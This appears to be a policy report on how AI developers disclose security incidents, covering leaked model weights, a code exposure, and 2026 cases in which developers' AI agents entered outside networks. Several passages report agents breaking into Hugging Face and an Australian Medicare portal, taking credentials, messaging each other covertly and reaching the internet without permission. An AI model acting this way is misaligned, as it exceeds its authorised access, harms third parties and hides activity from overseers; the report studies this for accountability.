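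In a letter to Meta that June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal suggested that "leak" was too generous a term, putting it in quotation marks and arguing that the company should have known the model would spread. In the letter, published in Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and what it had done to track the copies. A company that distributes a model widely enough can lose control of it without a break-in, which leaves its security team with no intrusion to report.

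On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and others noticed that it expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning its numbers had been rounded so that it would run on cheaper computers. Mensch called it an old model and told readers to "stay tuned" for better ones. VentureBeat reported that he also commented on the Hugging Face post, where he suggested that the poster credit Mistral and did not demand the model's removal.

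Meta responded in about four days, Mistral in three, and Anthropic in less than one for both its files and its code. Denial would have been pointless because strangers already had copies. The forum breach at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year because the hacker apparently never published what he had taken. This suggests that companies quickly confirm the loss of a secret when outsiders can already see it, but may not confirm it at all when outsiders can't see it and no law requires disclosure.

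Companies much more often play down the loss, although their reassuring statements have often been accurate. Nobody broke into Anthropic to get Claude Code's source code, so "not a security breach" was correct in the ordinary sense. Mistral's model probably was old, and Mensch was fairly frank about how it got out. But the statements mostly addressed customers' likely concerns about the safety of their own data. Anthropic didn't discuss how much a competitor could learn from half a million lines of its code, and a company has little reason to publish that assessment.

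Anthropic would find this approach harder now that its shares are listed. The SEC said in its 2023 release on its disclosure rule that accidental exposures can count as cybersecurity incidents, so calling a leak a packaging mistake wouldn't settle whether the company had to tell investors.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier developer's weights

Meta and Mistral each lost control of a complete model in these cases, but both had given the weights to outsiders. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of one of its leading models. The evidence is thinner for the past year than for the preceding period, which the International AI Safety Report surveyed.

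The unauthorised use of Mythos doesn't qualify as theft of the model, because the group reportedly never held a copy. It sent requests to a model running on machines it didn't control. Anthropic could end that kind of access by closing the account or moving the model, but it couldn't cut off access to a stolen copy.

Attackers who breached Fireworks AI reached partly built AI models in some cases, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Fireworks mainly runs openly available models, so these were probably versions that customers were adapting for their own use. They may have been valuable to the customers without being especially dangerous to anyone else. The reports don't say whether the attackers copied the models or only accessed them.

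### What developers have promised to report

The safety frameworks that leading AI developers published in 2025 covered preventing the theft of model weights at length but said little about disclosing a theft. Their promises to inform governments mostly depended on a model's capabilities. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed protection beyond the company's basic level. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. xAI came closest to covering a theft by saying it would contact law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event.

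A stolen model copy whose safeguards had been removed could arguably fall under Google's or xAI's wording, but the company would decide that privately, and none of these promises includes telling the public. The state laws don't require developers to promise anything about a theft that has harmed no one, so the firmest voluntary commitment is still the EU code's five-day deadline.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. The Forum announced the agreement in March 2025. It would clearly cover a new way of extracting weights from a running model. It might not cover an intruder's use of a stolen password, because every industry faces that threat, even though a model may be more likely to be stolen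 that way.

The Mercor theft shows why ordinary private warnings matter. Mercor handled data for several AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company after the breach. Any other developer whose naming habits appeared in the stolen data could have had the same weakness as Anthropic. A private warning would have been enough for that developer to change its names, without a public announcement from its competitors.

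## Disclosure when an AI company's own agents break into others

In 2026 several AI developers learned that their own agents had entered other organisations' networks during testing and training. Agents are AI models that can browse websites, run programs and take other actions with little supervision. Nobody had told the agents to enter these networks.

Breach laws mostly put the duty to notify on the organisation that lost the data, because lawmakers did not expect intruders to report their own break-ins. When the intruder is a company's AI agent, the company has a record of what the agent did, but the victim may not have noticed the break-in.

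| Developer and victim | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Public learned | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, a dormant German wiki | Several weeks earlier in 2026 | By June, outside researchers suggest | Not stated | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
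| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Not stated | Not stated | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August | Apparently Meta |
| Google, three companies | May | Not stated | Not stated | September | The press |

The earliest of these events happened in April, but no developer in the table announced any of them until Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

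### How long it took to notice

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked its own agents to it. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation, which found the link on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal server. The leaders handling it did not realise how the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed once the security team tightened access. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

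If a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a regulator could argue that OpenAI discovered a loss of control in May, when its staff first saw the signs. That was eight weeks before it told anyone outside the company. OpenAI could reply that its staff had only seen odd behaviour on its own machines. That reply seems more convincing for May than for early July.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare break-in when it happened. The portal holds statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, not patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs begun after the Hugging Face attack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed it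 (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if his company had not emailed the agency (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

So Australians probably know about the breach because a different victim, Hugging Face, noticed a different attack. Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after that attack. It told an Australian parliamentary committee that it had found no break-ins at Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is decent evidence that Anthropic's agents didn't break into those sites, though it depends on what the company searched for.

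OpenAI found more cases as it kept looking. By the end of July it had found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had affected more outside organisations than it first reported (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026)). On 5 August it described two more incidents, both at outside organisations that test its models. By October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records. The review goes back to November 2025, so it could still find cases older than any in the table.

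### How long it took to tell

The public learned of the Medicare breach 98 days after it happened. For the first 55 days OpenAI apparently didn't know. It then knew for 29 days before telling the agency, and the Australian government had the news for the last 14. (These figures use the American date of the break-in, 18 June. In Australia it was early on 19 June, so the total there is 97.)

OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address the agency uses to receive security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and the agency's security team first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived, according to documents tabled in parliament in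 November. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so the last few days without a public announcement seem to have suited the government.

The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified and used. It ended with the word "Best", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. It also contained a serious error, stating that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for its handling of the breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its fuller account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that trusted the email might not have changed its passwords and keys.

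Australian officials also understated the wider problem at first. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that OpenAI's visits to three other government sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A few days later, OpenAI said that its agents had used an exposed access key at one, a state health department, and had retrieved operational logs from another. It later reported a fifth site. The government could not easily have corrected its account alone, because it needed OpenAI's records to know what to look for.

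Kwon gave the parliamentary committee two explanations for the delay. He said first that OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but this is less convincing because the email was still inaccurate after four weeks of work. He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact. This seems plausible, because the email resembles the notes that security researchers send when they find a flaw in someone else's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers such notes, though OpenAI reserves the right to change or depart from it. Unlike in this breach, however, a researcher who reports a flaw hasn't normally used it to take files.

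OpenAI's handling of the German wiki also depended on how staff classified the event. Agents had filled the site with roughly 17,000 posts addressed to each other. On 5 September, a day after outside researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed this (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). It said it had treated the episode as misalignment, its term for a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend, rather than as a security incident like the one at Hugging Face. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation, but this does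 not address the leaders' reported silence.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Staff can flag an incident, and safety teams then decide whether the public should hear about it. The deadlines depend on the track they choose, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Track | Target for publication |
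|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, including cases that involve third parties | None |

OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone in the last track. The Medicare breach presumably would have too. The framework therefore sets no deadline for the cases where outsiders are most likely to need the information.

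OpenAI published six incident reports with the framework. It had discovered several of the incidents on 25 May, 114 days earlier, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known of it for five weeks. A public report might have drawn attackers to the flaw, which Services Australia had confirmed only about a day before. That was a good reason to leave the breach out, but it doesn't explain the late email.

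In the week before the October hearing, OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to a new break-in within 48 hours. Kwon credited real-time monitoring, which sets off an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. This shows that quick notice is possible, though the upcoming hearing gave OpenAI a strong reason to hurry.

Google confirmed only after a press report in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests in May, so the report seems to have prompted the disclosure. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian news report, counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such a break-in in 2026. It isn't clear when Google found out, or whether it had already told the three companies privately. Anthropic's and Meta's statements look more voluntary,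 but both came within about two weeks of OpenAI's first admission, when the companies could expect questions about their own agents. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their incidents months after they happened.

### Whether any law required the notices

None of the laws covered so far clearly required a developer to tell the organisation its agent had entered.

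The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it would presumably fall below California's reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face attack did. The SEC's rule would not normally cover a break-in at another organisation, and it did not yet bind OpenAI or Anthropic. Australian privacy law requires notice of some breaches of personal information, but the Medicare portal held only combined statistics. Even if it had held personal information, the duty to notify would have fallen on the agency, which didn't know about the breach.

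The EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, comes closest to covering these cases. If the Medicare break-in counted as serious, OpenAI's report was due by about 17 August. It is doubtful that it did, because Marles called the impact relatively minor. The report would also have gone to the AI Office, which has no duty to warn an Australian agency. The code fits the wiki case even less well. OpenAI had signed the code, but The Next Web argued that the company had a point in saying no clear standard existed for such cases.

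The company makes the first judgement on all of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California law and the EU code, says that staff investigate a possible incident and then analyse whether the law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". Outsiders don't see that analysis, so if a developer classifies an event wrongly or in its own favour, usually no one else will know.

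A reporting duty on the victim would not have helped either. A federal audit in late 2025 recommended that Australia consider ways for Services Australia to be told promptly when other organisations lose Medicare numbers, because the agency could not legally require them to share this, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The recommendation was about personal identifiers, so it would not have covered the portal.

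The same audit makes OpenAI's delay look more ordinary. Services Australia took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 breaches that it disclosed to the privacy regulator between 2018 and 2025, while OpenAI took 29 days. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those cases involved assessing the risk to individuals, but AI companies aren't the only organisations that report breaches slowly.

### The inquiries and what followed

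US senators were asking about late disclosure before the Medicare breach became public. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and asked when the company had learned of them and why it had not disclosed them. He cited a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked why METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had received only one week of data, as the New York Times had reported.

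OpenAI's email reached Australia on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in Washington, the date of Blumenthal's letter. No public evidence links the email to the letter, and OpenAI may already have been preparing the email. Blumenthal asked for answers by 24 September, the day the Medicare breach became public. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any. Senator Hawley opened his own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September.

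An official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. That power might cover a false statement about safety, but it would be harder to apply to late disclosure alone. California's attorney general is also reportedly looking into the attack, and 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence.

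Australia's response has been the most public. Albanese set up a task force and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary committee on 6 October, so Kwon came instead and apologised. He said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The government was still considering whether the break-in had violated Australian law.

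By early December, none of these inquiries appears to have produced a penalty for a late notice. Democrats have signalled that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents will be on their oversight agenda in the new Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, and some of the bills before Congress could cover break-ins by agents. Australia plans an AI safety law in 2027 and is considering mandatory reports of cyber incidents that involve AI. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support such a rule. This is a small concession, since the company now says it will notify victims at once even when it doesn't fully understand what happened.

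## Whether the incentives to conceal outweigh the duties to report

An Australian parliamentary committee was questioning OpenAI in October 2026 when the company promised to notify victims of its agents immediately. A developer that discovers someone has copied its weights may face no such pressure, because only a dozen of its own staff might know. Its decision whether to report the breach may then depend mainly on the consequences it expects from staying silent.

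### A model of the choice

A company that announces a breach pays for it straight away, through a lower share price, lawsuits and perhaps lost customers. A company that conceals the breach pays nothing unless someone exposes it. If that happens, it suffers the same bad news later, plus a penalty and the extra trust it loses for having hidden the breach. In money terms, concealment pays when:

cost of disclosure > chance of exposure × (cost of disclosure + penalty + lost trust)

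The answer flips when the two sides are equal, which gives a break-even chance of exposure:

break-even chance = cost of disclosure ÷ (cost of disclosure + penalty + lost trust)

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, derive the same fraction without the term for lost trust.

Suppose a private developer with $20 billion in annual revenue is about to sell $20 billion of new shares when it finds that an intruder has copied its best model. Its executives think announcing the theft would lower the share price by 2.5 per cent, so the company would raise $500 million less. If it conceals the theft and the news comes out later, the buyers sue and recover the $500 million. These numbers are invented, but the sale is the size of the one OpenAI was reportedly planning in late 2026.

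The penalties in the table are the legal maximums, except for Yahoo's. American securities law has no single cap. A court can set the penalty at a fixed sum per violation or at everything the company gained by breaking the law, whichever is greater. The last column assumes that exposure also costs the company $1 billion in lost trust, or 0.1 per cent of the value of a $1 trillion company.

| Penalty for concealment | Amount | Break-even chance, penalty only | Break-even chance, with $1 billion of lost trust |
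|---|---|---|---|
| California, Illinois, or New York for a first violation | $1 million | 99.8% | 33% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 99.4% | 33% |
| SEC, the amount Yahoo's successor paid | $35 million | 93% | 33% |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, one year of silence | $365 million | 58% | 27% |
| SEC, a penalty equal to the gain | $500 million | 50% | 25% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 45% | 24% |
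| AI Incident Reporting Act, one year of silence | $730 million | 41% | 22% |

The state fines do almost nothing to deter concealment. A company that feared only the fines would conceal the theft unless it was nearly certain that someone would expose it. Losing trust matters far more, but nobody can measure that loss in advance, and an executive who wants to stay quiet can easily persuade himself that it would be small.

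Most of these penalties would not apply to this theft. The states would impose no fine because they require no report until the theft leads to someone's death or injury. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act, not only the voluntary code, and the two federal bills are not law. The SEC would have a case only if the company misled people buying its shares, but the company would probably have to mislead them to keep the theft secret.

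The law is strongest while a private developer is selling shares. At other times, the developer faces almost no penalty for concealing a theft that has hurt nobody. The incentives to conceal then outweigh the duties to report, mainly because there are hardly any duties.

### Evidence on companies that kept quiet

It is hard to study whether companies behave as the model predicts, because a successful cover-up leaves no data. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) looked at cover-ups that failed, using a sample of 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, an outsider discovered the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days and said nothing. The companies had treated the rest as immaterial.

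| | Disclosed attacks | Withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in share value over three days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Average fall over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The attacks that companies withheld were also more serious on two other measures, the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen. Companies seem to be hiding the more serious attacks. The researchers found no police requests for secrecy in the withheld cases, so such requests don't explain why companies stayed silent.

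They also estimated when managers decide to speak. Investors mark down every silent company a little in case it is hiding something, so a manager gains from silence only if the announcement would cost more than that markdown. The average disclosed attack cost 0.72 per cent. If disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss managers would admit to, that limit would be twice the average, or 1.44 per cent. Dividing this by the 3.56 per cent fall after withheld attacks gives 40 per cent. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already see about a 40 per cent chance that one has happened. (This is not the break-even chance in the table above, which concerns exposure.)

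The 40 per cent figure depends on assuming an even spread. It is also probably too low, as Amir and colleagues acknowledge, because part of the fall after exposure is a penalty for the company's silence. The gap between the two groups of attacks is better evidence than the estimate based on it.

The study provides less evidence about stolen secrets. Most of the attacks exposed confidential data such as card numbers and medical records, and customers or banks can notice when criminals use them. Thefts of intellectual property fall into a smaller category of 58 attacks that also includes attacks that shut down websites, so the results for thefts can't be separated. A stolen design is less likely to come to light than a stolen card number, so concealment is probably more common for secrets, but the study can't confirm this. The study also predates the SEC's 2023 rule.

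The companies that did not disclose attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker governance, and they were less often in high-tech industries, where shareholders sue more. A listed AI developer is closely watched and likely to face lawsuits, which makes disclosure more likely. A private one may have no analysts following it. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of their work, says that companies usually give immateriality as their reason for silence but that the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits.

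Clear rules do seem to change behaviour. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded their company's shares based on attacks they had not disclosed. They did this less where state law clearly required a report and more where they had discretion over reporting. The SEC's materiality test, which would govern most thefts from a listed developer, leaves much to discretion.

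Executives may also overestimate what disclosure costs. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied the retailer Home Depot, which lost the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. They used 20 weeks of debit-card sales processed by one bank at 302 stores. Angry customers could easily switch if a rival Lowe's store was nearby, so the researchers compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with the 114 that did not. They found no difference in sales between the two groups after the breach became public.

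That result is less firm than the title suggests. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 10 per cent, although the figures for store visits make a fall much above 5 per cent unlikely. The method also can't detect a loss that hit all the stores equally. Still, Home Depot's customers had lost their own card details. An AI developer's customers lose nothing when someone copies its weights, so they have even less reason to leave. Its investors are more likely to react.

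### Evidence on whether reporting laws work

Laube and Böhme built a mathematical model of two companies and a regulator. They found that without audits, no fine is large enough to make a company report a breach if reporting costs it anything, because in the model an unreported breach then has no chance of being exposed. If the fine equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator has to audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering all of them would have needed more than 40,000 audits.

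That number is a good argument against such a law for the whole economy, but it is a weak argument when the law covers only AI developers. The drafters of the EU's code expected its duties to apply to five to fifteen companies, so auditing half of them would mean three to eight audits. The model also supports reporting laws where one company's breach endangers others and where the authority can turn reports into useful advice. The first condition probably holds, because AI developers share suppliers and attract the same intruders. The second depends on whether the authority does anything with the reports.

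The model assumes that an audit finds any breach the company failed to report. A real auditor might miss a theft from a server whose logs no longer exist. The model is also theoretical, and its authors say that evidence is lacking on how well authorities use what companies report.

The best-known evidence on actual laws comes from *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). US states passed breach-notification laws at different times, so the paper could compare identity theft in states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. It used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

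The effect is modest, and the estimate relies on complaints from victims, who often could not say how the thief had got their details. Romanosky and colleagues describe two possible causes in the draft. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close an account, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices. Only the second could work for stolen model weights, because the public has nothing to freeze. The study doesn't measure how many companies obeyed the laws.

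The researchers chose not to count breaches, because a reporting law reveals more of them and so makes them seem more common. The same caution will apply to AI. If California's yearly totals rise after a change in the law, that may mean only that companies have started reporting.

Surveys of security staff suggest that many companies break the existing rules. *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026) presents a survey by Bitdefender, which sells security software. About half of the 1,200 security and IT staff surveyed had experienced a breach in the past year. Of these, 55.2 per cent, or roughly 330 people, said they had been told to keep a breach confidential even though it should have been disclosed. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the interviews took place between April and June in the United States and five other countries.

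| Year | Told to keep a breach quiet | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42.0% | More than 400 people at companies with at least 1,000 employees |
| 2025 | 57.6% | More than 1,200 people at companies with at least 500 employees |
| 2026 | 55.2% | Those among 1,200 people who had experienced a breach |

The rise since 2023 is doubtful because the samples differ, and the 2026 percentage covers only people who had been through a breach. The American figure for 2025 was 73.8 per cent, according to Bitdefender (2025), which seems high. An instruction to keep quiet isn't always a cover-up. A lawyer may ask staff not to discuss a breach while the company prepares its notice, and an engineer who thinks a breach is reportable may have misread the law. In the 2023 survey, 30 per cent said they had actually kept a breach confidential, according to Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams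 told to keep breaches confidential* (2023).

None of these surveys asked separately about stolen trade secrets, and Bitdefender benefits when managers worry about breaches. But even if the true share is half what Bitdefender reports, many staff have felt pressure to hide breaches they believed their company was legally required to report. That pressure is unlikely to be weaker where no law requires a report.

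Shortly before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters wrote that a Stanford University group that tracks transparency had found only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

### The Uber conviction

In 2016, hackers stole the personal information of 57 million users and drivers of the ride-hailing company Uber while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over an earlier hack. Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, did not report the new hack. *Ex-Uber security chief accused of covering up hacking* (Pettersson, 2020) describes charges that he instead paid the hackers $100,000 in Bitcoin.

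Hunton's *Former Uber Security Chief Found Guilty in Criminal Trial*, a law firm's account, adds that Sullivan's team had the hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement and that he allegedly did not tell Uber's general counsel. The company told the commission and the public only in 2017, after Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious federal crime and actively concealing it. Obstruction carries a maximum of five years in prison and misprision three. Prosecutors asked for 15 months, according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023). The judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that defendants in similar future cases should expect prison. He was probably the first security executive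 to face criminal charges for mishandling a breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November (McKeown, 2025, *USA v. Sullivan*). Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to hear it.

The Uber case is probably the strongest personal deterrent to hiding a breach. A $1 million fine is negligible for a company worth a trillion dollars, but a felony conviction matters a great deal to the person who decides whether to report. Uber also paid $148 million to settle with the states. The cover-up harmed others too, because the same hackers went on to attack another company.

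But both crimes required more than silence. Sullivan obstructed a pending investigation and took active steps to conceal the hackers' crime, including the payment and the agreement. An executive who learned of a stolen model and told nobody, with no investigation pending, would have committed neither offence. On the public facts, OpenAI's executives concealed less than that in April 2023, because they told their staff and board about the theft of design details, though not the authorities.

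The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers makes the precedent more relevant. If investigators have asked a developer about its security, an executive who hid a theft of weights from them would be much closer to Sullivan's position.

Security chiefs also have good reason to fear taking the blame for a decision made above them, because the SEC sued SolarWinds' security chief along with the company before dropping the case. The sensible response is to put their advice in writing, which makes concealment harder because someone may later find the document.

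### Who might expose a stolen model

Employees are the most likely source of information about a concealed breach. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law think tank LawAI. It also protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger that breaks no law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, update the employee each month on their response, and brief their board every quarter.

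Suppose a security engineer at the company in the Monday-night example sees that the company has told no one about the theft of its weights, and nobody has been hurt. She can't report the silence as a violation, because the company had no duty to speak. If the company had promised in its safety framework to tell the authorities about thefts, or had publicly claimed that its weights were secure, she could report the broken promise or the claim.

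Otherwise she must show that she belongs to the narrower group and reasonably believes there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it. She probably belongs to the group, since security staff deal with the risk of theft. The danger is harder to show, but the definition covers a developer's "storage" of a model. She could therefore argue that the company had stored a model where a thief could take it, and that the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

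California's general whistleblower law may give an engineer a simpler route to protection. It protects employees who tell the police about a violation of the law, and breaking into a computer is a crime. In 2015 a California appeals court applied it to a dental practice that fired an employee after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. By that reasoning, an engineer who told the FBI about the intruder would be reporting a crime, even if her employer had broken no law. No court appears to have decided whether this reasoning covers a breach at an AI company.

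Other gaps are harder to get round:

- SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, though the outside investigators whom a company hires after a break-in may know more about it than most of the staff.
- Nor does it explicitly protect anyone who goes to a journalist, even if people are in immediate danger.
- The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with $1 million for breaking the law's other rules. The employee can also sue for damages.
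- The law doesn't stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous complainant, which would be easy if only a dozen people knew about the theft.

LawAI points out that New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it covers contractors, as well as dangers to public health that break no law.

Under the SEC's whistleblower programme, anyone, including a contractor, whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what the agency collects. If the developer in the example paid a $500 million penalty for misleading its investors, the whistleblower could receive $50 million to $150 million. People can apply anonymously through a lawyer, and companies must not use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting the agency. In 2023 the SEC fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, for separation agreements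 that made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

That is a far stronger incentive to report than anything in SB 53. It applies only to violations of securities law, so it would cover a private developer that misled buyers of its shares but not one that said nothing to anyone.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would best fit a case of stolen model weights. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if the company had broken no law. The bill doesn't appear to have passed by December 2026.

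Auditors could also raise the chance that a concealed theft is exposed, but companies will pay for their own yearly audits, which Illinois requires from 2028, and no state requires auditors to report a theft to the authorities. Investors' advisers may be more thorough before a share sale, because their clients' money is at stake.

Victims exposed several of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, but the theft of a model has no outside victims until someone uses the model. The thief is more likely to reveal it. Security staff quoted by Sussman say attackers now threaten to tell regulators about a breach if the company doesn't pay, and a person who posts the weights online reveals the theft within days. A state that wants to use the model in secret will do neither. A developer that conceals a theft therefore runs the greatest risk of exposure when a criminal has the model and the least when a foreign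 intelligence service does, although the public might have more reason to know about the second.

How long a breach stays secret also depends on how many people know about it. OpenAI told its whole staff about its 2023 breach, and the news took more than a year to come out. A company that told only a dozen people might keep the secret for much longer, but it would have fewer people to look for the intruder, and every engineer who left would still know about the breach.

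### What silence costs apart from fines

A company that calls the FBI on the first day may get its model back. Suppose the developer in the example would lose $20 billion in business if a rival obtained the stolen copy. If an early call raised the chance of seizing the copy in time by only five percentage points, the call would be worth $1 billion, twice the cost of a public announcement. The call might not raise the chance at all if the thief were a state that had already moved the file to its own territory, but the company rarely knows that in the first week, when the call is most useful.

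A late notice can also let an insurer refuse a claim. Silence makes it harder to warn suppliers or ask rivals whether they have seen the same intruder. If a company lies to its investors, it has to repeat the lie in every later deal. A new chief executive has little reason to protect a predecessor's secret and may reveal it, as Uber's did.

The disadvantages of concealing a breach explain why some companies report breaches that no law covers. Most of these disadvantages are reasons to tell the authorities, insurers and suppliers privately. They give a company much less reason to tell the public.

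### Changing the incentives

Keeping reports confidential makes reporting much cheaper. If the developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that officials would leak its report, the expected cost of reporting is 2 per cent of $500 million, or $10 million. The rest of the $500 million is not a cost of reporting, because if the theft becomes public in some other way, the company loses that money whether or not it told officials.

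| What the law requires | Penalty | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | $1 million | 99.8% |
| Public announcement | $600 million | 45% |
| Confidential report | $1 million | 91% |
| Confidential report | $600 million | 1.6% |

Keeping reports confidential does little to encourage reporting when the fine is only $1 million. Combined with a large fine, confidentiality makes reporting the better choice even for a company that thinks it would almost certainly not be caught. The EU comes closest to this combination for companies that signed its code, though it is unclear whether the Commission could fine them for missing the five-day deadline. The American states keep reports confidential, but their fines are small and they don't require companies to report a theft that hurts nobody. Confidentiality also doesn't help investors, who still need to be told the truth before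 they buy.

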